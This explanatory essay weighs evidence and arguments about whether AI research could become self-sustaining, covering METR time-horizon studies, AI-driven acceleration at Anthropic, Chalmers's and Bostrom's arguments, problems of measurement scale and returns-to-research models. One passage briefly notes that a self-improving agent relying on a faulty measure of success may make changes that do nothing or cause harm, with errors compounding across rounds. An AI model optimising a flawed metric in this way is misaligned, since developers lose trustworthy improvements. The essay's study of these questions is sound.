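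An agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people 16 hours, though it may finish them much faster. The failure rate is therefore too high for people to give it a task of two working days and rely on the result without supervision.

According to Chan and colleagues, the length of tasks AI can complete at first doubled about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. They extrapolate the recent trend to tasks of several months by mid-2028. The forecast depends heavily on the pace. Going from 16 hours to a three-month project of about 500 working hours requires five doublings, which would take 15 months at the recent pace and almost three years at the older one.

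A shortage of long tasks has limited how precisely METR can measure time horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. A few months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview to be "at least" 16 hours and said this was near the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Once a model can do most of the long tasks in a set, the estimate of its horizon depends on a handful of results.

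METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

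People often read METR's chart as a forecast about work in general. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that many who share it imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The original tasks were mainly software tasks whose results METR could score. These are much closer to AI research than to most office work, so the chart is better evidence that AI can take over AI research than that it can replace knowledge workers in general. It still provides little evidence about the parts of research that nobody can score.

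### Research where answers can be checked

Mathematics provides the best evidence that machines can do original research. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, which works on computer-checked mathematics.

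Lucas and Penrose argued that no machine could match human mathematical insight. The new proofs show that their reasoning about Gödel's theorem can't be used to predict which theorems machines can prove, though the proofs don't refute that reasoning. The claim that AI can only recombine known results is also hard to maintain when AI solves problems that specialists had tried and failed to solve.

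It is less clear whether the same ability carries over to AI research. People had already posed the problems, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who checks it. The model made no progress on about nine in ten problems, but this hardly matters if each attempt takes little compute and a checker can identify the successes. An AI system doing AI research with the same success rate would need much more compute if testing each idea required a large training run.

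An AI agent can make a small change to a training method, run a brief experiment and see whether the score improves. Chan and colleagues see this fast feedback as a reason to expect progress in AI research, and contrast it with biology, where feedback is often slower, noisier or more expensive. But a small experiment can be a poor guide to what will work in a large model.

### Finished tasks, written code and faster research

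Narayanan's point that AI can write most of a firm's code without making the firm much faster also applies to AI laboratories. The amount of code written is easier to measure than finished tasks or research progress, but it is the least informative of the three. In October 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, estimated that AI could write 90% of the code and still make engineers less than twice as productive. One reason is that AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code.

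A finished task is worth more than a line of code, but work that passes a test may still be unusable. Chan and colleagues cite a March 2026 study by Parker Whitfill and colleagues, which found that software projects would not accept many of the AI-written changes that pass a standard coding benchmark. Completing a useful task also speeds up a project only if the project was waiting for it. If writing code takes up half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before.

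Staff can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work, so surveying them doesn't settle how large the speedup is. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgement is still a reason to be cautious about surveys. In May 2026 METR reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied on a staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

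Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would have to be converted into research progress, and estimates of the conversion differ greatly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* starts from Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the fourfold productivity gain it observed, or roughly a fortyfold gain. Redwood Research guessed that making researchers work about five times as fast would be enough, in which case a fourfold gain would come close. It read a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying that about eight times would be needed.

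METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures how fast the models improve instead of measuring productivity. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment and received only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis, which somewhat weakens Salvaggio's complaint that Anthropic commissioned the study. Salvaggio's complaint about the redactions is still valid.

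METR's main measure was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', and the data don't show which.

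Progress could also have sped up for reasons other than AI assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR ruled out one alternative explanation, faster growth in the computing power used to train models. METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but this is a tentative judgement.

An earlier speedup gives reason for caution. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that top scores on a similar index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. AI was doing little AI research then, so a new training method can evidently speed up progress this much. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the recent doubling comes on top of the earlier speedup.

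Anthropic's estimate was similar. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's private version put the central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The evidence therefore suggests a real acceleration at Anthropic, probably due in large part to AI, but its size is uncertain and it mostly concerns tasks with clear answers.

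### When the acceleration would sustain itself

The pace of progress could double once without doubling again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, examines what it would take for the pace to keep increasing. It defines acceleration as self-sustaining once AI systems can make progress accelerate without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training compute.

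People mean different things by recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill explain that some writers use the term for any feedback from better models to further improvement, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, or for progress without people. Recursive self-improvement is already happening under the loosest of these definitions. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the competing terms back to Good and finds that writers coined most of them and never used them again.

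AI can help to improve AI without making progress accelerate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the numbers of researchers and chips stay fixed, and each improvement in AI takes 40% more work than the one before. If each improvement also makes research 30% faster, the next will take about 8% longer (1.4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.08), so progress will slow down. If each improvement makes research 50% faster, the next will take about 7% less time (1.4 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.93), and progress will accelerate for as long as those numbers hold. The threshold is 40%, where the gain in speed exactly offsets the extra work.

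Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback into links and estimate the strength of each. The most uncertain link is how much an improvement in a model's capabilities raises the rate at which researchers find better algorithms. Cunningham and Whitfill describe their numerical estimates as a loose first draft. The acceleration might fade if data, computing power or experiments ran short, or if models became better at finding algorithms but not at other things. They don't find the evidence for any of these possibilities overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

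Chan and colleagues cite this paper when they write that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. METR's figure of 1.9 can't show how near the threshold is. Anthropic's computing power and staff were not fixed while METR measured its progress, so the study didn't test whether AI alone could keep the acceleration going. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica.

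In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Recent forecasts have therefore been too low, but their errors don't establish how strong the feedback is.

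Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research, but crossing it doesn't show that progress has become self-sustaining. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, while agreeing that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

### Choosing problems and judging results

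Sceptics can accept nearly all of these figures and still doubt that AI will take over research. Someone has to decide which problem is worth a year's work, notice when a promising result is an artefact, and drop a project that is failing. These judgements rarely come with a score, and their consequences may take months to appear. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction.

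METR's November tests support this view. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of its own researchers' job. Its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and wants much more work on the subject.

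OpenAI's records of what agents do fit the same pattern. The company sorted the agents' output into six kinds of research work, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output of every kind grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. This may reflect the company's caution as much as the agents' inability, since a company has good reasons to leave such decisions to people.

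Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) survey the technical work on self-improving agents in *What Improves, Who Drives It*. They point out that an agent can become better at its tasks while the procedure that improves it stays the same, a difficulty much like the one Walsh raised. An agent that relies on a faulty measure of success may also make changes that do nothing or cause harm, and these errors can build up from one round to the next.

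Other evidence, however, suggests that AI systems can do parts of AI research. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems were sometimes better than experts at predicting which research ideas would work or which next steps were worth taking. AI systems have also found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research. One automated pipeline produced its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, although workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

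These results suggest that research judgement consists of several abilities, and that machines could have some without the others. Predicting which of two proposed experiments will succeed takes judgement, but running the experiments eventually shows the answer, and developers can train a model on thousands of such answers. They have far fewer examples of someone founding a productive new line of research, and people may disagree for years about whether a particular line was productive. Sceptics therefore have a stronger case against machines developing new approaches to AI than against machines steadily improving existing ones.

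Acceleration in AI progress could be self-sustaining even with people still doing some of the research, as long as it didn't require more of them. A few hundred researchers might go on choosing the problems while AI agents did everything else. To rule out self-sustaining acceleration, a sceptic has to argue that the need for human judgement would grow as the rest of the work sped up, until those researchers could no longer keep pace. That argument would be weaker if AI designed evaluations that METR's staff wanted to use, and stronger if agents at Anthropic and OpenAI finished ever longer tasks while the companies' models improved no faster.

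## Whether intelligence can be measured and compared

Task lengths and success rates measure how well machines do particular jobs, but Good and Chalmers drew a conclusion about intelligence. The induction behind an intelligence explosion requires each machine to be more intelligent than its maker by at least a fixed amount. Chalmers acknowledges that this makes sense only if intelligence exists and can be used to compare different systems.

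### One quantity or many

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a general intelligence called g. Critics reply that g is an artefact of the statistics, or that it means nothing outside our species. Thorstad counts two of Chalmers's commentators, Jesse Prinz and Chris Nunn, among those who doubt that general intelligence is a coherent idea. Another commentator, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, objected that any measure people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers replied that a human-centred measure would still capture something people care about, so an explosion on that measure would matter enormously.

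This reply assumes that a single measure of intelligence exists. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny this in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They describe general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Someone could list every type of mental task, weight each one and combine the results into one score, but another, about equally plausible method might give the same system a very different score. For example, seeing the objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, but nothing shows that this ability belongs with solving verbal puzzles, or how much it should count. IQ tests don't help, because language models can beat the human average on them without having the broad abilities that high scores may indicate in people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that if nobody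 can rank minds on a single scale, "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially".

The objection is much stronger against some comparisons than others. A system that did better than another at every task would rank higher on any reasonable weighting of the tasks, so a machine that far surpassed people at practically everything would count as superintelligent whichever model of intelligence someone used. Chalmers's induction depends on comparing the machines in between, which are harder to rank because they might be far ahead of people at proofs and behind them at running a project.

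### Surroundings and the ability to learn

The AI researcher François Chollet made another argument against the idea in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes Chollet's summary that the brain is one piece of a system that also includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. Chollet thought our environment, not our brain, currently limits our intelligence. If so, a better artificial brain in the same surroundings might achieve little more than the old one.

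Chollet also complained that believers treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owner almost supernatural control over the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answers that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. That is a fair reply, since the difference between human and chimpanzee brains clearly matters a great deal. But the reply also remarks that the civilisation of 2017 would look like magic to people in 1517. This example favours Chollet, because human brains hardly changed in those five centuries while culture and tools changed enormously.

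When other commentators raised embodiment and culture, Chalmers answered that developers can build these in if they are crucial, for example by giving an AI system a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems. Automated researchers who read one another's results would already have a culture of sorts. However, each step would take longer if laboratories and instruments had to improve along with each new system. Chollet's objection would then be about what limits the speed of the process, and "more intelligent" would still have a meaning.

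In 2019 Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes this as capability per unit of input, where the inputs can include training data and computing power. If two systems play a new game equally well, but one needed a hundred practice games and the other a hundred thousand, the first is far more intelligent on Chollet's definition, despite their equal skill. Developers could keep raising a model's skill for years by training it on more data without making it more intelligent in this sense.

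In automated research, skill may be enough for tasks with plenty of practice material, such as writing code that passes tests. Efficient learning matters more for tasks with few examples, such as founding a productive new line of research.

### Thinking faster and thinking better

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Hutter (2012) uses a thought experiment about minds in a simulated world to distinguish speed from intelligence. If faster computers speed up the minds and their surroundings equally, the minds notice no change and become no more intelligent, however large the speedup.

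If the computers speed up only the minds, their surroundings seem to them to slow down. Each mind can think longer about each observation, so its decisions should improve, though there may be a limit to how much a mind can work out from little information. If only the surroundings speed up, the minds get more information for each decision but less time to consider it. Like the faster minds, automated researchers could think a great deal between experiments, but a training run on the same chips would take as long as before.

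The boundary between speed and intelligence isn't sharp. A faster chess program can search more in the same time, so it finds better moves. But if two programs always give the same answers and one is faster, it is unclear whether the faster one is more intelligent. Chalmers agreed that the line is hard to draw. He suggested separating gains in speed from gains in algorithms, then stipulating which of them count as intelligence. This settles how the word is used, but forecasters still have to say which kind of gain their forecasts rely on.

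### The argument without intelligence

Chalmers also restates the argument without the word "intelligence", replacing it with two abilities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. H is an ability that people care about and that rises with G. In the original argument, intelligence served as both G and H.

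To state this exactly, give each system a positive number G for its level of the first ability. Let G′ (read "G prime") be the highest level of G in any system that it could create. Chalmers then needs two premises:

1. G is self-amplifying, starting from us. People can create a system with more G than they have, and from there on, a system with k times as much G as another (where k is more than 1) also has at least k times as much G′.
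2. H loosely tracks G. For every level of H, there is some level of G above which every system exceeds that level of H.

Suppose people have a G of 100 and the best system they can build has a G of 110, so their G′ is 110. The new system has 1.1 times as much G as they do, so its G′ is at least 1.1 × 110, or 121. G eventually exceeds any level by the same induction as before. By the second premise, H does too, absent defeaters.

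As in the original argument, the premises need to hold only for one family of systems and a limited number of generations. If H had to rise a hundredfold and this took a thousandfold rise in G, 73 generations that each raised G by 10% would be enough. A rise in G may also raise H indirectly, by improving the ability to create systems that have H.

This version no longer depends on a single scale of general intelligence, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection doesn't directly apply to it. It depends instead on two claims about how particular abilities correlate, and either could be false.

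### Programming and scientific judgement

Chalmers suggests that G could be programming and H some specific reasoning ability. H could be scientific judgement, for example, which is the ability to choose worthwhile problems and tell real results from artefacts.

The first premise is open to doubt for programming. Developers now create better artificial programmers by training models, which takes data, experiments and computing power as well as code. If the hard part is choosing the right experiments, a large gain in programming skill may bring only a small gain in the ability to create better programmers. Programming skill would then not amplify itself, because improving it would also require scientific judgement. Chalmers allows for this case, since G and H can amplify each other jointly if high levels of both lead to significantly higher levels of each. In that case, however, a laboratory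 whose models improved only at coding would not have started the process.

The second premise is a weak claim, which limits what it can support. For example, judgement might gain one point whenever programming skill doubled. If programming skill grew by 10% per generation, judgement would then take about seven generations to gain a point. The premise would still be true, since judgement would have no ceiling, but progress might be very slow. The premise would be false if judgement levelled off however good the programming became, perhaps because judgement comes from experience of long projects. In METR's November tests, models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, which is compatible with either a slow rise or a ceiling. Scores for both abilities over several generations of models would help to distinguish a slow rise from a ceiling.

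Chalmers warns that abilities that go together in people need not go together in artificial systems, so human experience is a poor guide to how these systems' abilities are related. An indirect route to better judgement is more promising. Excellent programmers might build simulated research projects in which later models could practise their judgement, but they would still need a way to tell good judgement from bad, which developers find hard.

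A singularity within years would therefore require judgement to track programming skill closely, rising fast enough to improve the next few generations of models.

### The choice of scale

The first premise compares ratios, so it depends on the scale, as the original argument did. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithm. The logarithms of 100, 110 and 121 are about 2, 2.041 and 2.083, so the machines' first gain is now 2.07% and their second 2.03%, and the returns have begun to diminish. Chalmers would admit only measures that fit our intuitive sense of intelligence. Intuition may rule out some absurd scales, but we can hardly use it to choose between a scale and its logarithm.

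Chess shows how much this choice matters. As Ord explains, the usual rating, Elo, is a logarithm of playing strength. The odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths, so equal steps in rating multiply the odds by the same factor. The table, which ignores draws, follows an imaginary program that gains 400 points a decade on an opponent who never improves.

| Year | Lead in rating | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
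|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 20 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 30 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The three columns describe the same games, but the rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially, and the share of games won has almost stopped rising.

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it, citing a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, exponential increases in computing power over time produced only linear gains in performance. Thorstad adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would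 accept. If the linear pattern holds generally, exponential growth in intelligence would require super-exponential growth in computing power.

Thorstad invites anyone who dislikes these metrics to supply others that show exponential gains. Two such metrics are the odds of winning at chess and METR's time horizon. The linear gains in chess and Go therefore depend on measuring them in Elo. But this reply directly covers only the two games. For weather or oil, a defender would have to find another scale and show that it was at least as natural as the one Thorstad uses.

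The reply also doesn't meet Thorstad's main demand, that whoever chooses a scale should explain why gains on it bring proportionate gains in the ability to design AI. Odds at chess clearly don't, since a program with a thousand times better odds against a grandmaster isn't a thousand times better at designing programs. Rescaling also doesn't reduce the computing power needed. If each extra 400 rating points takes a large multiple of the previous amount, that much is still needed when the same gain is described as a tenfold improvement in odds.

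Some economic models of the improvement loop avoid the problem by measuring efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run. That number has a clear meaning. But Ord points out that these models describe an explosion of labour, and that there is still no model of growing intelligence.

### What survives a change of scale

Ord works out which conclusions do not depend on the scale used. Two measures count as similar here if, whenever one grows without limit, the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar. If the quantity reaches infinity on a certain date, its logarithm does too, so a mathematical singularity on one measure is a singularity on every similar measure.

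Whether growth counts as super-exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a measure of capability stands at 2, 16, 512 and 65,536 in four successive years. It multiplies by 8, then 32, then 128, so its growth rate rises steeply. Its logarithm to base 2 is 1, 4, 9 and 16, which multiplies by 4, then 2.25, then about 1.8, so its growth rate falls. Two researchers using these different scales could therefore correctly report rising and falling growth rates for the same machines.

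The claim that AI makes AI progress much faster avoids this difficulty if people compare dates. Suppose a laboratory uses AI to build a system in one year that would otherwise have taken it five. It has made five years of progress in one year on any scale, because changing the scale doesn't change which system it built. The five years must be an estimate, since nobody can observe the same laboratory without AI. METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic compares how fast an index rose in two different periods, so a different scale for the index could change it.

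Ord's result doesn't apply when only one of the two measures has an upper limit. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. For a system that works through a series of tasks, the equivalent is the average number of tasks per mistake, which is 1 ÷ (1 − accuracy). This is 10 at 90% accuracy, 100 at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9%, and it goes to infinity as accuracy approaches 100%. If the system stops making mistakes on some date, tasks per mistake has a mathematical singularity on that date, even though accuracy is still finite.

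Ord compares this to an episode in physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it was an artefact of the coordinates. The singularity at the centre remained whatever coordinates they used.

Hutter gave a similar example in 2012. If a chess program's intelligence I rises steadily towards 1, which stands for perfect play, the rescaled measure 1 ÷ (1 − I) goes to infinity, even though there is no real explosion in intelligence. Hutter found the original scale more plausible, but added that even on a bounded scale, a tiny advantage among near-perfect systems might decide which survived or held power.

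METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between failures. Ord notes that an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability, at any length, on the kinds of task in METR's set. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Likewise, a system with unlimited computing efficiency might still be weak at tasks where there is no clean way to score its answers. In Chalmers's terms, G would have gone to infinity without a corresponding increase in H.

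### Reading a test near its ceiling

Sceptics can misread a scale as easily as enthusiasts can. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that AI research has diminishing returns, as part of what it presents as a refutation of the intelligence explosion. It uses scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects. Yearly gains on the test fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on research and development grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion over about the same period.

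But no score can pass 100%, so a model that already gets 90% can gain at most 10 points. The yearly gains therefore had to shrink as scores approached the top, whether or not research was becoming less productive.

The gains look different when measured by the share of mistakes removed. A rise of 16.1 points from a score of 44% removes about 29% of a model's mistakes, and a rise of 3.6 points from 88% removes 30%. The shrinking gains in points therefore don't establish that returns fell, though they may have, because removing the same share of mistakes for several times the money would be a worse return.

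El Louadi's other main chart shows the error of AI models falling smoothly from 2012 to 2025, with no sudden acceleration. However, El Louadi calculated the curve from the growth in training compute, not from measured results, using a published scaling law that predicts a model's error from its training compute. The curve can therefore bend only if the growth in compute changes, and it would look the same even if AI had begun to find much better algorithms. Testing whether research is yielding less requires comparing measured progress, on tasks that models have not nearly mastered, with the effort that produced it.

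## Whether research gains outpace rising difficulty

Better AI systems can do more research, which brings the next improvement sooner. But researchers usually make the easiest discoveries early, so each improvement also takes more work than the last. Progress accelerates only if research capacity grows faster than the work required.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats this as a question about investment. An AI system can use some of its thinking to improve its own thinking, and the outcome depends on how much improvement this yields. He illustrates this with the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in December 1942. The key number there was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to.

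For AI, k would be the amount of further improvement that each improvement makes possible. If k is 0.9, one improvement leads to 0.9 of another, then 0.81, and so on, and the total levels off at ten times the original improvement. If k is above 1, the total never levels off. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons took two minutes to double because a small share of them came out after a delay. With no delay, they would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k, so the speed of growth depends on the time per cycle as well as on k.

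Yudkowsky describes three possible worlds. In one, an "intelligence fizzle", k is well below 1 because many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal step in performance. Millions of copies of John von Neumann would then achieve little more than one copy would. For example, if w units of work bring an improvement of log₁₀ w, a million units bring an improvement of 6. Adding those 6 units to the next round of work raises the improvement only to 6.000003.

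A post from Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, shows that if the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of current intelligence, then intelligence grows over time T like T log T, barely faster than linear growth. Its author finds it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns of this kind, as chess does.

In the second world, k is slightly above 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, even though it is full of intelligent people who reinvest what they discover. If the same holds for machines, AI would raise the growth rate gradually, and people would have some time to react.

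Yudkowsky argues for something closer to an intelligence explosion. Evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently didn't become exponentially harder to produce. People have also never been able to use the gains from science to get larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI system could buy more hardware and rewrite its own algorithms.

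The evidence from evolution is weak because it concerns how long natural selection took, and engineers may run out of easy improvements at a quite different rate. Yudkowsky admits that this version is heavily oversimplified. He mainly asked for better theory, with each side specifying its expected curve of returns precisely enough that historical evidence could contradict it.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

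Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) offers a simple formula, which Thorstad examines in detail:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of this quality-weighted effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit.

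The formula's prediction depends on how optimisation power and recalcitrance change as intelligence, I, rises. If the machine does the designing, optimisation power rises in proportion to I. With constant recalcitrance, dI/dt is then proportional to I, and growth is exponential, though possibly at a modest rate. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and growth is only linear. In Bostrom's explosive case, recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so dI/dt is proportional to I² and growth is hyperbolic.

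In Bostrom's example, outside designers working alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months. But the system also contributes design effort, which starts out equal to theirs and rises with its intelligence. The first doubling then takes about 7.5 months. Intelligence reaches a thousand times its starting level just before 18 months, when it becomes infinite.

Bostrom cites the history of computing as a reason to expect recalcitrance to fall. If capacity doubled every 18 months while effort stayed roughly constant, each unit of capacity became easier to add, because a doubling from 100 adds a hundred times as many units as a doubling from 1. Thorstad objects that effort rose enormously and that hardware capacity isn't intelligence.

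Thorstad finds Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance no stronger. Bostrom suggests that engineers could simplify the first brain emulation so that it ran faster, let a system read the whole Library of Congress, or give it more hardware. Thorstad accepts that such things may well happen but sees nothing to suggest that the gains would continue for long. People already have the Library of Congress, for example, and it has improved their abilities only to a limited extent. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might produce superintelligence at once. That is possible, but it restates the hope for an explosion without giving evidence for it.

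### How much harder ideas become to find

Thorstad's evidence about effort comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared progress in several fields with the research behind it. Between 1971 and 2014, the semiconductor industry kept chips doubling in power about every two years by increasing its research about eighteen-fold. Research productivity, the progress made per unit of research, therefore fell by the same factor.

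Other fields show the same tendency. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet growth in crop yields slowed. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. People catch the easiest fish first, and the remaining fish live deeper and are harder to fool.

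Machines might avoid one cause of the decline, since they can master a large body of existing knowledge more easily than people can. But Thorstad argues that most of the difficulty lies in the problem itself, which automated researchers would also face.

Given this evidence, AI research is unlikely to stay equally easy. Whether progress would slow depends on how fast the difficulty rises. From 1971 to 2014, chip power doubled about 21.5 times while research effort rose eighteen-fold, so each doubling took only about 14% more research effort than the one before. If each doubling had by itself increased research effort by more than 14%, chip progress would have sped up.

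*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a sceptical essay, points out that faster chips run better chip-design software, yet chips have not improved at a runaway rate. The best answer is that people did most of the chip research, and better chips don't produce more engineers. In a fully automated laboratory, however, better AI software would directly provide more or better researchers.

The figures for chips also weaken part of Thorstad's case against Bostrom. Thorstad concludes that hardware improvements became more recalcitrant, and the effort per doubling did rise eighteen-fold. But Bostrom's formula uses the effort per unit, and 21.5 doublings multiply chip power by about three million. The effort to add one unit of chip power therefore fell by a factor of about 165,000. Bostrom was wrong to assume constant effort, but correcting this only slows the hyperbolic growth in the example. Thorstad's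 other objection is much stronger. If intelligence rose only linearly while chip power rose exponentially, each unit of intelligence did become harder to add.

### A model of automated research

Economists who study innovation have an equation that keeps the two forces apart. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software. If A doubles, a laboratory can do the same AI work with half the computing power. E is the effective amount of research labour, human or automated. The equation leaves out computing power and data as separate inputs.

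Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

(1/A) × dA/dt = E^λ ÷ A^β

The number λ (lambda) measures how much extra research labour helps. When E doubles, progress becomes 2^λ times as fast, which is twice as fast if λ is 1 and about 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5. The number β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β unless labour increases to compensate.

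While people do the research, E depends on how many researchers a company can hire. Under full automation, E depends on the software, and Chan and colleagues assume that it is proportional to A. This assumption is easy to justify when software progress reduces the compute needed to run finished models, since halving the compute per automated researcher lets the same chips run twice as many. Progress may instead make training more efficient, so that the same chips produce a more capable researcher. E is then proportional to A only if greater capability adds as much to E as a proportional increase in the number of researchers, an assumption that Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable.

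Writing E = kA, where k is now just a constant that converts software quality into researchers, gives:

(1/A) × dA/dt = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

A doubling of software quality now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there is more labour, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder. The growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. It stays constant if r is exactly 1 and falls if r is below 1.

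The threshold also makes Chalmers's proportionality thesis more precise. An automated workforce that grows in proportion to the quality of its software is not enough to accelerate progress, because the research also gets harder.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from past data, even though machines did little of the research. If software quality grew at a steady rate while the number of researchers also grew steadily, the rising labour must have just offset the rising difficulty. In that case, r equals the number of doublings in quality for each doubling in research labour. For chips, 21.5 doublings in power went with about 4.2 doublings in research effort, which makes r about 5. Thorstad's leading example of declining research productivity is therefore well above the threshold. The figure for labour alone would be lower because, as Chan and colleagues note, Bloom's measure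 of effort includes spending on equipment. These figures are also only for chips, and AI software needs its own estimates.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r by comparing progress in three areas of AI research with the number of people publishing papers in each. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide, running from about 0.7 to 2.1 in one area, 0.4 to 2.7 in another, and 1.1 to 3.2 in the third. Two of the three intervals therefore include values below 1, at which automated research would slow down.

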